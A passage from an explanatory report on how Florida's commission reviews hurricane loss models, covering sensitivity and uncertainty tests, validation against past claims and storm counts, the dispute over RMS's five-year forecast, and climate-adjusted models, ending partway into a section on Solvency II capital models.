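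The system also depends heavily on modellers reporting their own errors. The auditors may discover a Type III difference during a regular review, but those reviews happen only every two years. A modeller that expects immediate suspension has an incentive to delay its report, although it would then have to misstate when it found the error or reveal the delay.

### Planned updates

Modellers also change their software on purpose between reviews. The Florida Commission has a quicker procedure for a platform update, which changes the software that runs the model but should not affect Florida losses. A senior officer, an actuary, a statistician and a computer scientist certify for the modeller that the results are the same. The chair reviews the notice with at least two auditors and can demand the full comparison of results. Insurers may use the new platform for up to 60 days while the modeller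 waits for the chair's letter.

Verisk requested approval for its Touchstone 2025 platform on June 13, 2025, the last day of that month's hearings. The acting chair reviewed the request with input from two auditors, and the Florida Commission's letter to Verisk (2025) is dated June 19. Moody's won approval for its model on June 12 (Mixides, 2025, *Moody's releases Version 25 of North Atlantic Hurricane Models for insurance applications*). On June 20, it requested approval for a new version of its Risk Modeler platform. Two auditors again gave input, and the Florida Commission's letter to Moody's (2025) followed on June 26.

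Six days is enough time to check certificates, but not to do another full audit. The procedure is reasonable if the update leaves losses unchanged, but the chair can approve the update on the modeller's word, without seeing the figures.

Updates to ZIP Code data get more scrutiny because they can change losses. When the Postal Service changes a ZIP Code's boundaries, the point that represents its location in the model may move nearer to the coast or farther inland. The modeller must provide maps and new results, and explain any loss cost that changes by more than 1%. If the change follows logically from the new geography, the chair can approve it without a new vote. An increase of 1.2% can therefore be acceptable in a planned ZIP Code update but lead to suspension if it comes from an unreported difference in the model.

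### Expiry and the current cycle

An approval expires even if the modeller reports no errors and makes no changes. This forces modellers to add recent storms and meet the latest standards. In Verisk's 2025 update, changes to the historical storms and simulated events alone raised average loss costs by 7.7%. Without an expiry date, insurers could have kept using the older, lower estimates indefinitely.

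The deadline for submissions under the 2025 standards was November 1, 2026. That was a Sunday, so under the Florida Commission's rules it moved to Monday, November 2. The Commission plans to review the submissions in January 2027, with site visits from January to April and any second visits in April and May. It plans to vote between May and July 2027. Approvals under these standards will expire on November 1, 2029.

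Public documents do not yet show which modellers submitted. In the previous cycle, anyone who wanted to see an initial submission had to make a public records request, according to the Florida Commission's *Model Submissions* page. The January meeting should reveal the names, because members discuss each modeller's submission separately and in public.

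## Sensitivity and uncertainty tests, with Florida's numbers

Two of Florida's statistical standards require modellers to test how inputs affect a model's output. The sensitivity analysis (Standard S-2) identifies which inputs change the output most, and the uncertainty analysis (Standard S-3) identifies which inputs contribute most to its spread. Modellers must act on what they find or explain why they did not.

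The methods come from a study that the Florida Commission paid for. In *Demonstration Uncertainty/Sensitivity Analysis for Modeling Hurricane Effects* (2001), Iman, Johnson and Schroeder built a deliberately simple hurricane model and showed modellers how to analyze it. They published their results in a journal as *Assessing Hurricane Effects. Part 1* (2002), on sensitivity, and *Assessing Hurricane Effects. Part 2* (2002), on uncertainty. Johnson, a statistician, was leading the Professional Team in November 2025.

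### Why the inputs must vary together

The Florida Commission rejects the easiest way to test a model, changing one input at a time and leaving the others alone, because it cannot detect interactions between inputs or account for correlations among them.

An interaction occurs when the effect of one input depends on the value of another. In the 2001 demonstration, damage to a $100,000 house starts at 50 mph and grows with the cube of the windspeed above that level, reaching 100% at 140 mph. The owner pays for the first $1,000 of damage. The table applies that damage curve to invented windspeeds, with surface wind at either 80% or 90% of the speed of the wind higher up.

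| Wind higher up | Surface ratio | Surface wind | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 mph | 0.8 | 64 mph | $0 |
| 90 mph | 0.8 | 72 mph | $461 |
| 80 mph | 0.9 | 72 mph | $461 |
| 90 mph | 0.9 | 81 mph | $3,087 |

Each change alone adds $461, but both together add more than three times the $922 a modeller would expect from testing them separately.

Correlations between inputs matter because some combinations are more common in nature than others. The most intense hurricanes, for example, tend to have small cores. A test that increases intensity without shrinking the core will produce many storms of a kind that rarely occurs.

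### The 300 storms of Form S-6

Form S-6 is the table of results for both standards. The Florida Commission supplies 100 combinations of inputs for each of hurricane categories 1, 3 and 5. The ranges for categories 1 and 5 are as follows.

| Input | Meaning | Category 1 | Category 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central pressure | Air pressure at the storm's center | 975–990 millibars | 900–920 millibars |
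| Radius of maximum wind | Distance from the center to the strongest winds | 12–40 miles | 5–25 miles |
| Forward speed | How fast the whole storm travels | 10–20 mph | 10–20 mph |
| Windfield shape | How windspeed changes with distance from the center | Modeller's own range | Modeller's own range |
| Conversion factor | Ratio of surface wind to wind higher up | 0.80–0.95 | 0.80–0.95 |
| Far-field pressure | Air pressure outside the storm | 1,006–1,020 millibars | 1,006–1,020 millibars |

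Each storm travels due west and comes ashore near Miami Beach. The modeller simulates 12 hours of each storm over a grid of 840 points about three miles apart, 682 of them on land. Every land point has the same imaginary house, a one-story masonry building from 1995 with a gable roof and no shutters. The insurance covers $100,000 of damage to the structure, with no deductible.

For each storm, the modeller adds up the losses at all 682 houses and divides the total by their combined insured value of $68.2m. In the form's example of a category 5 storm, the total loss is $4,767,326, or 6.99%. The form calls this percentage a loss cost, although it is the loss from a single storm and not a yearly average. The modeller also reports and maps the average loss at each house for each storm category, a further 2,046 figures.

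The Professional Team uses the modeller's files to repeat the analysis before its visit. During the visit, the modeller presents its own analysis, which uses the model's own vulnerability functions.

Models use different inputs, so a modeller may replace some of the six inputs with others. It may also use quantiles instead of the supplied values. For a quantile of 0.345, the modeller enters the value below which 34.5% of its own distribution lies.

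### Latin hypercube sampling

The form uses only 100 runs per category, chosen by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a small sample evenly over each input's range. Testing ten values of each of six inputs in every combination would take a million runs per category.

The method divides the range of each input into 100 intervals of equal probability and draws one value from each interval. It then shuffles the values for each input and combines them into 100 storms. The conversion factor, for instance, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.80 and 0.95, so each of its intervals is 0.0015 wide and provides the value for one storm.

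Ordinary random sampling would leave about 37 of the 100 intervals empty on average, because the chance that 100 random draws all miss a given interval is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Helton and Davis compared random and Latin hypercube sampling on a series of test problems in *Illustration of Sampling-Based Methods for Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis* (2001) and found that Latin hypercube samples tended to give more stable results.

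Even so, the method guarantees coverage only of each input separately. If the inputs are independent, about one storm in 100 will have two particular inputs both in their top tenth, and only one in 1,000 will have three. A sample of 100 will therefore usually miss the extreme combinations that might cause the worst losses. Form S-6 tests how the model behaves across ordinary combinations. A separate standard limits the sampling error in county loss costs to 2.5%.

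### The two formulas

The sensitivity analysis uses the standardized regression coefficient. The modeller fits a linear regression of the loss on all the inputs at once, which gives a slope for each input: the change in loss for each extra unit, with the other inputs held constant. These slopes are hard to compare because the units differ. A millibar of pressure is not comparable to a mile of radius. The modeller therefore converts each slope, β, into a coefficient, b:

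b = β × (standard deviation of the input) ÷ (standard deviation of the loss)

A coefficient of 0.5 means raising the input by one standard deviation raises the predicted loss by half a standard deviation. A negative coefficient means the loss falls as the input rises.

Iman and colleagues use an example to show why the regression must include all the inputs. One hour into the simulation of a category 5 storm, the windspeed at one point on its path had a simple correlation of +0.187 with central pressure. This seems to mean that weaker storms, which have higher central pressure, bring stronger winds. But the standardized coefficient from the regression was −0.212, which has the sign physics predicts.

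The correlation was misleading because storms with higher pressure also tended to have larger radii in the sample. Those two inputs had a correlation of 0.49, and the coefficient for the radius was 0.808. Multiplying these gives an indirect effect of about +0.40, which outweighs the direct effect of −0.212. The two effects add up to almost exactly the observed correlation.

The uncertainty analysis uses the expected percentage reduction in variance, where variance is the square of the standard deviation. If Y is the loss and X is one input, the formula is:

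Expected percentage reduction = 100% × Var(E[Y | X]) ÷ Var(Y)

E[Y | X] is the average loss for a given value of the input. The numerator measures how much that average varies as the input changes, and the denominator is the total variance of the loss. The result is the percentage by which the variance would fall, on average, if the input's true value were known.

To estimate each input's share of the variance in the model's output, Iman and colleagues first ran the model with all the inputs varying, which gave the total variance. Then, for each input, they ran the model with only that input varying and the others held at their averages, and divided the resulting variance by the total. With six inputs, this takes seven sets of 100 runs, or 700 runs, for one hurricane category.

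The second stage is a shortcut that is exact if the model is linear and the inputs are independent. Otherwise it is an approximation, because the loss from an average storm may differ from the average loss over many storms. In that case, it also partly reintroduces the one-at-a-time method that the standards reject.

### What drives losses in weak and strong hurricanes

The Florida Commission publishes demonstration results with the form. These use a stand-in vulnerability function from the Professional Team, and the Commission warns that a modeller's own results may differ significantly. The squared coefficients in the table are calculated from the published coefficients.

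| Input | Category 1 coefficient | Squared | Variance share | Category 5 coefficient | Squared | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central pressure | −0.392 | 15.4% | 14.2% | −0.133 | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| Radius of maximum wind | 0.435 | 18.9% | 16.9% | 0.940 | 88.3% | 88.7% |
| Forward speed | 0.069 | 0.5% | 0.6% | −0.037 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Windfield shape | 0.600 | 35.9% | 37.6% | 0.113 | 1.3% | 1.7% |
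| Conversion factor | 0.363 | 13.2% | 15.0% | 0.337 | 11.4% | 12.8% |
| Far-field pressure | 0.094 | 0.9% | 1.4% | 0.060 | 0.4% | 0.7% |

For category 1 hurricanes, the windfield shape matters most, and three other inputs matter a good deal. For category 5, the radius of maximum wind accounts for nearly all the variance. Category 3 is in between, with the radius accounting for 43.7% of the variance and the windfield shape for 12.1%. The radius probably dominates in category 5 because a hurricane that strong wrecks houses wherever its strongest winds blow, so the total loss depends mainly on how wide an area those winds cover.

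To reduce the uncertainty in its category 5 loss estimates, a modeller should therefore start with better data on the size of intense storms. Better data on forward speed would make almost no difference.

The squared coefficients are close to the published variance shares. In a linear model, varying one input alone produces a standard deviation equal to its coefficient times the total standard deviation, so the squared coefficient is that input's share of the variance. For the radius in category 5, the coefficient is 0.9397, which gives 88.3% when squared, and the published share is 88.7%. The largest gap is for the radius in category 3, where the squared coefficient is 48.9% and the published share is 43.7%.

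This agreement depends on the model. In the 2001 demonstration, the coefficient for the radius in category 1 was only −0.026, which squares to less than 0.1%, yet Iman and colleagues found that the radius accounted for 10.1% of the variance. Someone who looked only at the coefficients would have dismissed the radius. A straight-line fit can miss an effect that rises over part of the range and falls over the rest. The houses in that study were 15 miles apart along the storm's path, so a slightly larger radius might have moved the strongest winds onto a house or past it.

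The shares need not add up to 100%. They total 86% in category 1 and 78% in category 3, where the inputs are independent. The remaining 14% and 22% appear to come from interactions, which add variance only when inputs change together.

In category 5 the total is 107%, probably because two of the inputs are correlated. In the input file, low central pressure tends to come with a small radius, at a rank correlation of 0.3. Low pressure raises losses and a small radius reduces them, so the effects partly cancel when both inputs vary, but not when the analyst varies one at a time. In a linear model, the cancellation would be 2 × 0.3 × 0.133 × 0.940, or about 7.5% of the variance, close to the 7% excess.

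### Who must file the form

Under the 2025 standards, a modeller must file Form S-6 only if it is new or has changed its windfield formulas in a way that could alter the conclusions of the sensitivity analysis. Other modellers describe their analyses in written disclosures, and the auditors review the work on site. The public model's submission, Florida International University's *Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model 8.3* (2025), contains charts of the coefficients and variance shares but no Form S-6.

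The Florida Commission plans to require the form from every modeller under the 2027 standards, and then in at least every second edition. If the usual timetable holds, the first hurricane forms under this wider rule will be due in November 2028. The Commission also plans a similar form for flood models in 2029.

The wider rule could make it easier to see why accepted models disagree, a use Iman and colleagues suggested in 2001. Two modellers that run the same storms can find out which inputs make their results differ. The comparison will be less exact if modellers replace the supplied inputs or use their own distributions.

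### Tests of logical relationships to risk

Standard A-8 sets simpler tests, which compare the loss costs of properties that differ in one known way. Loss costs must not rise with better materials or workmanship, stronger wind-resistant design or stricter enforcement of building codes, and they must fall as the deductible rises. The standard also requires loss costs to be above zero in every valid Florida ZIP Code.

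Suppose a model projects a loss cost of $4.00 per $1,000 for a wooden house and $4.30 for the same house with storm shutters. Shutters protect windows, so this result is illogical. The modeller may have assigned the wrong damage curve to one of the houses.

Other comparisons need to hold only "in general". Loss costs should be lower for masonry houses than wooden ones, for inland counties than coastal ones, for northern counties than southern ones, and for newer buildings than older ones. A modeller must explain any exceptions, and the auditors review the explanations.

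The standard also prohibits a significant change in loss costs where the risk hardly changes. Checking for such changes can expose errors that a simple ranking would miss, such as a sudden jump in loss costs between neighboring areas with similar houses and exposure to wind.

Form A-6 shows these relationships in charts. The modeller places standard sets of imaginary buildings at a list of locations and varies the deductible, year of construction, building strength and number of stories. The modeller also plots the loss costs of strongly built wooden houses against their distance from the coast. Private modellers may keep the form secret, but Florida International University published its version, which takes up about 70 pages.

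### Errors the tests can find

Iman and colleagues say experience has shown that well-chosen input samples are likely to expose mistakes in a program's logic. A coefficient with the wrong sign is an obvious warning. If losses rose with central pressure after the regression had allowed for the other inputs, the programmer might have reversed a subtraction in the wind calculation.

The tests can also show that a neglected input matters. In the 2001 demonstration, far-field pressure, the air pressure outside the storm, accounted for 28.8% of the variance in category 1 losses, second only to central pressure. It varies so little that a modeller might fix it at its average of 1,013 millibars. But the difference between the two pressures drives the wind, and a 3-millibar change in far-field pressure alters that difference by more than a tenth in a category 1 storm, where it might be only 28 millibars.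 The same change alters it by only 3% in a category 5 storm, where the difference is about 100 millibars.

That finding does not hold in the results printed with Form S-6, where far-field pressure accounts for only 1.4% of the variance in category 1, despite a wider range. The later analysis includes the windfield shape and conversion factor and uses different ranges for other inputs. An input's importance therefore depends partly on the model, so each modeller needs to test their own model.

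None of these tests requires a record of past disasters, so analysts could also run them on an AI risk model.

### Errors the tests miss

A model could pass all these tests and still project losses half as large as they should be. Halving every loss also halves the standard deviation, so the coefficients and variance shares don't change. The logical relationships also hold. If the correct loss costs are $4 for a weak house and $3 for a strong one, a model that projects $2 and $1.50 still ranks them correctly.

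Form S-6 also doesn't test storm frequency. It shows only what a given storm would do, such as a category 5 hurricane near Miami. A modeller could double the yearly rate of such storms in its event set, which would raise the model's loss costs, without changing any figure on the form.

The six inputs all describe the storm, and the house is always the same, so the form also does not measure uncertainty about how easily buildings are damaged. The 88.7% for the radius is a share of the variance from these six inputs, not of all the uncertainty about category 5 losses. The Florida Commission partly makes up for this elsewhere by requiring modellers to explain how uncertainty in their vulnerability functions affects the range around their probable maximum losses.

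Variance shares also depend on the ranges the modeller assumes for the inputs. Suppose a linear model has two independent inputs, one accounting for 90% of the variance and the other for 10%. If the modeller halves the range of the first, its contribution falls by three quarters, from 90 to 22.5. The total falls from 100 to 32.5, and the first input's share drops to 69%. The output now looks much less uncertain, but only because the modeller assumed a narrower range.

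The common input file prevents this for most of the inputs if modellers use the supplied values. An error in the official ranges would then affect every model, though, and agreement between the models would not reveal it. But each modeller chooses its own range for the windfield shape, which contributes most to the uncertainty in category 1.

Errors in a model's structure are even harder to find, because varying the inputs doesn't change the equations. In the 2001 demonstration, Iman and colleagues counted only the highest loss at each house over the 12 hours. A slow storm batters a house for longer than a fast one, but their method ignored any extra damage from the longer exposure. Forward speed accounted for 1.8% of the variance in category 1 and 7.0% in category 5. Those figures may be low because of the method, not because forward speed matters little in real hurricanes. If every modeller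 made the same simplification, they would all find that forward speed hardly matters, and only damage records from slow and fast storms could show whether they were right.

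## Checking a model against past losses

Florida's standards also require modellers to compare their results with real hurricanes. Three of the statistical standards cover this.

| Standard | Comparison | Main forms |
|---|---|---|
| S-1 | Modelled storm frequencies, tracks, intensities and damage with historical data | M-1, M-4 and S-3 |
| S-5 | Modelled losses in particular hurricanes with insurers' claims | S-1 and S-4 |
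| S-6 | Average yearly loss from simulated storms with the average from historical storms | S-5 |

The forms' numbers do not match those of the standards. For example, Form S-6, with its 300 test storms, belongs to the sensitivity and uncertainty standards, not to Standard S-6.

### Claims from recent hurricanes

Standard S-5 requires a model to estimate past insured losses "in an unbiased manner". The modeller needs claims from at least three insurers, including Citizens, the state's insurer of last resort. The claims must cover Hurricanes Irma (2017), Michael (2018) and Ian (2022), as well as Helene and Milton (both 2024) if data exist.

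For each hurricane, the modeller divides the losses by the total insured value and compares the model's percentage with the insurer's. It also breaks the results down by categories such as county or construction type, because errors can cancel in a total. Suppose an insurer covers equal values of wooden and masonry houses, and a storm costs it 6% of the value of the wooden ones and 2% of the masonry ones. A model that projects 4% for both gets the total right, but prices based on it would be too low for wooden houses and too high for masonry.

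The insured value should include houses that had no claims. Suppose a hurricane passes over 1,000 houses insured for $300,000 each, and 100 of them have losses averaging $30,000. The total loss of $3m is 1% of the value of all the houses but 10% of the value of the damaged ones. A modeller that lacks data on undamaged houses may use the 10% figure if it discloses this, but the comparison then cannot show whether the model predicts damage to the right number of houses.

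The standard sets no maximum error, so the auditors must judge whether the modelled losses are close enough to the actual ones. Outsiders can see only part of the evidence. Form S-4, which contains four comparisons for homes and one for commercial residential property, is public, but Form S-1, which uses Citizens' claims, may be a trade secret. This is unfortunate because a modeller cannot leave Citizens out of Form S-1, whereas Form S-4 does not specify which insurers to use.

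### Errors in wind, damage and legal costs

When comparing modelled losses with past losses, the modeller must use the winds its own model generates, not a published map of the storm's winds. This tests the whole model, but a wrong total does not show which part is wrong. Errors can also go unnoticed, because winds that are too strong can offset damage estimates that are too low.

An invented example shows how a modeller could separate the errors. A model projects losses of $8bn for a hurricane, but insurers pay $14bn. The modeller repeats the damage calculation with measured winds and gets $10bn, so $2bn of the gap comes from errors in the modelled wind. Using the prices builders charged raises the estimate by another $1bn. The remaining $3bn could have arisen because the houses were weaker than the model assumed, or because lawsuits raised the settlements. Comparing similar houses with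 and without lawsuits would help distinguish these causes, although owners may be more likely to sue over severe damage.

The Florida Commission checks a model's winds separately from its losses. Under Standard M-4, auditors compare the model's winds with observations from Hurricanes Charley (2004), Wilma (2005), Irma and Michael. A model that reproduces those winds but gets the losses wrong probably has a problem later in the calculation.

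Legal costs are harder to isolate. The Florida Commission classes lawyers' fees and court costs as claims-handling expenses, which loss costs exclude. But if a lawsuit increases a settlement, the larger settlement still counts as a loss. If a modeller fits its damage curves to such claims, houses will appear more fragile than they are, and the model will overstate losses if lawsuits become rarer. Karen Clark & Company's version 4.0 was the first certified model to account explicitly for excess litigation, according to the firm's announcement in Reinsurance News.

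### The 95% interval

Standard S-6 compares the average yearly loss across Florida from the model's simulated storms with the average from historical storms. The difference must be "reasonable" by statistical norms, and the modeller must report a 95% confidence interval for it on Form S-5. If the interval includes zero, the historical record gives no clear evidence that the two averages differ.

The modeller calculates the historical average by running the historical storms through its own model, as if they struck the property insured today, rather than by averaging past claims. This allows for the growth in coastal property since those storms, but it makes the historical and simulated averages depend on the same damage curves. If those curves understate the damage from every storm by half, both averages will be half as large as they should be and will still agree. Standard S-6 therefore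 mainly tests the simulated storms, and only the claims comparisons under Standard S-5 can show that the damage estimates are wrong.

The interval is also wide, because hurricane losses vary so much from year to year. *United States hurricane landfalls and damages* (Pielke, 2009) adjusted past American hurricane damage to 2008 values. In years with neither El Niño nor La Niña conditions in the Pacific, damage averaged $12.7bn, with a standard deviation of $30.4bn.

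Suppose the standard deviation of Florida's yearly losses is twice their average. The standard error of a 125-year average is then 2 ÷ √125, or about 18% of the average, and the 95% interval extends about 35% either way. A model with loss costs 30% too high would still fall within that interval more often than not. This calculation is rough because a few enormous losses dominate the record, but it shows why agreement with past losses is weak evidence that a price is right.

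### Testing the storm counts

Standard S-1 applies similar tests to the parts of a model, such as the number of hurricanes a year. Modelers often represent that number with a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a constant average rate. Florida's reference set, the official list of storms for these comparisons, has 75 landfalling hurricanes from 1900 to 2024, or 0.6 a year. The table compares the record with a Poisson distribution at that rate.

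| Florida landfalls in a year | Years in the record | Years expected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 68.6 |
| One | 31 | 41.2 |
| Two | 16 | 12.3 |
| Three or more | 4 | 2.9 |

A chi-square test checks whether gaps like these are larger than chance would usually produce. For the four rows above, the p-value is about 0.11, so chance alone would produce a mismatch at least this large about 11% of the time. The distribution passes at the usual threshold of 0.05. But if the analyst merges the last two rows, the p-value falls to about 0.04 and the distribution fails.

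The Florida Commission warns that the chi-square test may not be rigorous enough and asks for graphs as well. It also requires modellers to justify differences from the historical record, which lets auditors ask why a modeller chose a particular test.

### How little the record shows about the strongest storms

Only three of the 75 hurricanes were category 5 at landfall in Florida. That gives a rate of 0.024 a year, or once in 42 years, but three storms are too few to measure the rate well. A standard 95% interval for a Poisson rate runs from about once in 200 years to once in 14 years.

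Southwest Florida has had no category 5 landfall in the 125 years, although it has had six in category 4. This does not mean that the true rate is zero. If category 5 hurricanes strike there at a yearly rate r, the probability of seeing none in 125 years is:

e^(−125r)

Setting this equal to 5% gives r = 3.0 ÷ 125, or 0.024 a year. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one such storm would have been above 95%. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. After n years without an event, the 95% upper limit on its yearly rate is about 3/n.

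The record is therefore consistent with a category 5 landfall in southwest Florida as often as once in 42 years, the observed rate for the whole state, but also with one in 1,000 years. For an insurer that covers houses only in that region, the choice of rate could determine whether the 1-in-100 probable maximum loss includes a category 5 strike. A modeller must choose the rate using physics, data from nearby coasts and judgement, and the local record can rule out only the highest rates.

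### Fitting and testing on the same storms

A model will look more accurate if the modeller tests it on the same storms used to build it. The Florida Commission's rules allow this, and modellers use one set of historical storms, the Model Base Hurricane Set, for both calibration and validation. This tends to bring the two averages in Standard S-6 closer together, because the modeller has already fitted the simulated storms to the historical ones.

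The same problem affects claims. When the Commission recertified RMS's model in 2006, RMS highlighted its detailed 2004 claims data and new research on how easily houses are damaged, according to Insurance Journal (2006). If a modeller has used claims from a hurricane to adjust its damage curves, a good match for that hurricane shows that the adjustment worked, but not how well the model would predict losses from the next one.

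As a deliberately silly example of a good fit, Pielke found a correlation of 0.33 between the number of goals in England's FA Cup final and damage in the following American hurricane season. Years with at least three goals averaged $11.7bn in damage, compared with $6.7bn for years with one or two. Someone who searches enough data will find patterns like this, and only new seasons can show that they are useless for prediction.

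One solution is to fit the model without some of the storms and then test it on them. But with so few storms, leaving out Ian, for example, means losing some of the best recent evidence on damage. A modeller could instead leave out each storm in turn, refit the model to the others and test it on the one left out. Form S-3 lists the years used for fitting and for validation in separate columns, so it can reveal an overlap in the data for the simulated storms, but it does not prohibit one.

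The Florida Commission could test models more easily by asking modellers to run their previously accepted versions, unchanged, on new hurricanes such as Helene and Milton. Standard S-5 instead tests the new version, which the modeller may already have adjusted to fit those storms. The Royal Gazette reports that version 25 of Moody's model includes updates based on the 2023–24 hurricane seasons. A close match with Helene's losses would be stronger evidence of accuracy if it came from a version that Moody's had finished before the storm.

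### RMS's five-year forecast

All these tests depend on the past being a fair guide to the near future. RMS challenged that assumption after the destructive hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005. Its researchers argued that the long-term average could not reflect a recent rise in hurricane activity, and that too few hurricanes had made landfall to measure short-term changes precisely. They therefore used expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists' judgements that was already standard for earthquake hazards.

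*Atlantic Basin, US and Caribbean Landfall Activity Rates over the 2006-2010 Period*, by Boissonnade, Muir-Wood and Lonfat, describes the first workshop, held in October 2005, at which RMS asked four scientists how many hurricanes to expect over the next five years. The scientists concluded that American landfalls would probably exceed the long-term average by about 20% for categories 1 and 2 and by 35% for categories 3 to 5. They expected high activity in the Atlantic to last at least another 10 to 15 years.

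RMS projected that average hurricane losses in 2007–2011 would be about 40% higher across the Gulf Coast, Florida and the Southeast than the long-term record implied, according to Insurance Post's *RMS stands by +40% hurricane damage forecast despite benign 2006*.

Two rival firms, AIR and EQECAT, also produced near-term models, but this was not fully independent support. *A Review of the Performance of Near Term Hurricane Models* (Clark 2009) notes that Kerry Emanuel and Jim Elsner reviewed AIR's approach. Both had also been on RMS's panel of four. AIR told clients in 2006 that its standard model was more credible than its near-term one, and slides from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter show that EQECAT still recommended its long-term view.

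After RMS withdrew the five-year model from Florida's review in 2007, Howard Eagelfeld, a member of the Florida Commission, told Claims Journal that the auditors could not verify that the method of eliciting expert opinion was acceptable. They had doubts about how RMS chose the experts and about some of the questions it asked them. Eagelfeld said that no absolute rule excluded a five-year model, but that the Commission required scientifically sound practices.

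PropertyCasualty360 reported that RMS advised insurers to keep using the five-year version to manage their risks and to use the long-term version only to comply with Florida's rules. An insurer that took this advice could use the higher estimate to decide how much reinsurance to buy and the lower one to justify its prices.

### How the forecasts turned out

The next five years were quiet. The table combines Pielke's landfall rates with the loss figures in Insurance Journal (2008) and in AIR Worldwide's *A Retrospective on 10 Years of Modeling Hurricane Risk*, which also gives the actual number of landfalls. All figures are for the United States.

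| Measure | Near-term forecasts | Long-term average | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane landfalls a year, 2006–2010 | 2.1 (RMS) | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Total insured losses, 2006–2008 | $37.2bn (AIR), $40.8bn (EQECAT), $42bn (RMS) | $30bn | $13.3bn |
| Insured losses a year, 2006–2014, adjusted to 2015 values | None given | $13.7bn (AIR) | $4.7bn |

If RMS's rate had been correct, the chance of four or fewer landfalls in five years would have been about 2%, compared with about 13% at the long-term rate. The actual count, four, was about five times as likely at the long-term rate as at RMS's.

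The long-term average also overestimated losses. For 2006–2008, it was $16.7bn too high, compared with $28.7bn for RMS's forecast, so most of RMS's error would have occurred even if it had used the long-term average. AIR's standard model, which used the long historical record, projected nearly three times the actual losses for 2006–2014. No hurricane made landfall in Florida during those nine years, so there were no new claims from a Florida landfall to test damage estimates.

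Clark's firm concluded that the near-term models had overestimated losses for 2006–2010 by as much as $53bn. RMS replied that its model estimated average yearly activity and did not predict the number of landfalls in any particular five-year period. This is a fair point, but customers would have paid the higher prices during those years.

David Smith of EQECAT objected to the choice of starting year. He told PropertyCasualty360 (2011) that losses averaged about $3bn a year in 2006–2010 but about $15bn a year in 2004–2010. The three firms' near-term models were estimating $12bn to $13bn. By his figures, 2004 and 2005 accounted for about $90bn of the $105bn lost over the seven years.

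His objection is strong against anyone who uses the quiet years to dismiss a long-term model. It is a weaker defense of RMS's forecast, because the losses of 2004 and 2005 prompted that forecast and so are not an independent test of it.

Some of the main critics also had commercial interests. AIR competed with RMS, and Clark, who had founded AIR, was running another firm in the industry. Their conclusion that short-term forecasts had failed favored their own approaches, although the landfall counts are the same whoever reports them.

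### Consumer protection or a barrier to better science

Consumer groups wanted regulators to reject the near-term models. The Consumer Federation of America said the models had raised estimated loss costs by up to 90% in some areas. Birny Birnbaum of the Center for Economic Justice called RMS's change "an ad hoc adjustment at the end of the process". On this view, testing models against history stops modellers from raising prices based on a prediction that nobody can check until customers have paid.

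Research on hurricane landfalls gives this view some support. Pielke divided 1901–2008 into four equal periods and found 48, 54, 37 and 48 American landfalls, with no sign of a lasting increase. Weinkle assembled a global dataset of landfalls and also found no long-term trend. Atlantic hurricane activity had increased, but Pielke found that the increase was in the east, far from the American coast.

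The insurance industry thought Florida was ignoring a real danger. Robert Hartwig, chief economist of the Insurance Information Institute, accused the state of "wholesale denial over hurricanes". RMS argued that standards tied to the long-term average left insurers and customers less able to understand and reduce their risk. If hurricanes had become more frequent, prices based on the old average would have been too low, and insurers might have run short of money after a bad season.

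The lack of a trend does not disprove this, because a real change could be too small to detect. Suppose Florida's hurricane rate had risen by 20% in 1995. We would then expect about 22 landfalls in the 30 years to 2024, instead of 18. Chance would often produce a difference of that size, since the standard deviation of the count is about four.

Forecasts are just as hard to test. An analyst would need roughly 30 years of data to have an 80% chance of distinguishing RMS's national rate of 2.1 landfalls a year from the long-term rate of 1.5. That would span six consecutive five-year forecasts, all with the same rate. Pielke similarly concluded that it would take decades to know whether a successful forecast was skilful or lucky. He also pointed to one set of 20 models whose forecasts ranged from 8% below the long-term average to 43% above it. With so many forecasts, some will turn out well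 by chance.

So neither the quiet seasons nor two bad ones would be enough to show whether Florida was right in 2007. The better defense of its position is that the auditors could not verify how RMS had turned a few experts' opinions into a rate. That was a reason to reject RMS's forecast, but not to require the long-term average forever.

In 2007 AIR tried a compromise, replacing its near-term forecast with a second model based on past years when the Atlantic was unusually warm. The second model produced about 10% more hurricanes than AIR's standard model. Such a model uses real seasons instead of a forecast, but it has only about half as many years of data, so its estimates are less certain.

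### Climate-adjusted models

Florida now accepts models that adjust for climate change. Karen Clark & Company's version 4.0 included the effects of warming on hurricanes to date. In July 2023 the modelling firm Applied Research Associates announced that the Commission had accepted its first climate-conditioned model (ARA, 2023).

Under the 2025 standards, a modeller can use the official record of historical storms from 1900 to 2024, correct that record with additional data, or adjust it for climate change. It must justify its choice with current scientific and technical literature, and explain how any climate adjustment affects the frequency of landfalls in Florida. The auditors then review changes in the storms' frequency, intensity and tracks. An expert panel's opinion might support an adjustment, but the modeller would also need published research.

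A modeller can also leave the historical storms as they are and make the climate adjustment elsewhere in the model. It must then submit two versions of the storm frequency forms, with and without the adjustment, so regulators and insurers can see how much of an increase comes from climate change and how much from other updates.

The 95% interval is less useful if the modeller adjusts the historical storm record, because Form S-5 compares the model with the adjusted record. A modeller could add 20% to the frequency of past hurricanes, build a model with the same increase, and report close agreement. Form M-1 would reveal the change, since it shows the official storm counts beside the adjusted ones, but the auditors would have to decide from the published research whether 20% was reasonable.

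## Approving an insurer's own capital model

Florida's auditors can use past losses to roughly check the average loss a hurricane model predicts. Past losses are much less useful for checking the figure that insurance supervisors in Europe and Britain need, the loss an insurer has only a 0.5% chance of exceeding in the next year.

That figure sets an insurer's capital requirement under Solvency II, the European Union's solvency law for insurers, which took effect in January 2016. Britain kept the framework after leaving the EU but has since changed parts of it. The British supervisor is the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England. An insurer may calculate the requirement with its own internal model, but only with the supervisor's permission.

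### A loss expected once in 200 years

The PRA's guidance on internal models describes the capital requirement as the value at risk of an insurer's basic own funds, at 99.5% confidence over one year. Own funds are roughly the insurer's assets minus its liabilities. The value at risk is a fall in own funds so large that a worse one should happen only once in 200 years on average. The requirement covers investment losses, defaults by reinsurers and operational failures as well as catastrophes.

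For an insurer exposed to catastrophes, the result can depend on the assumed rate of a single very rare event. The table uses the earlier toy model, with storms of $1bn, $10bn and $40bn, and changes only the rate of the largest.

| Yearly rate of the $40bn storm | Average interval | Average yearly loss | 1-in-200 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 500 years | $0.23bn | $10bn |
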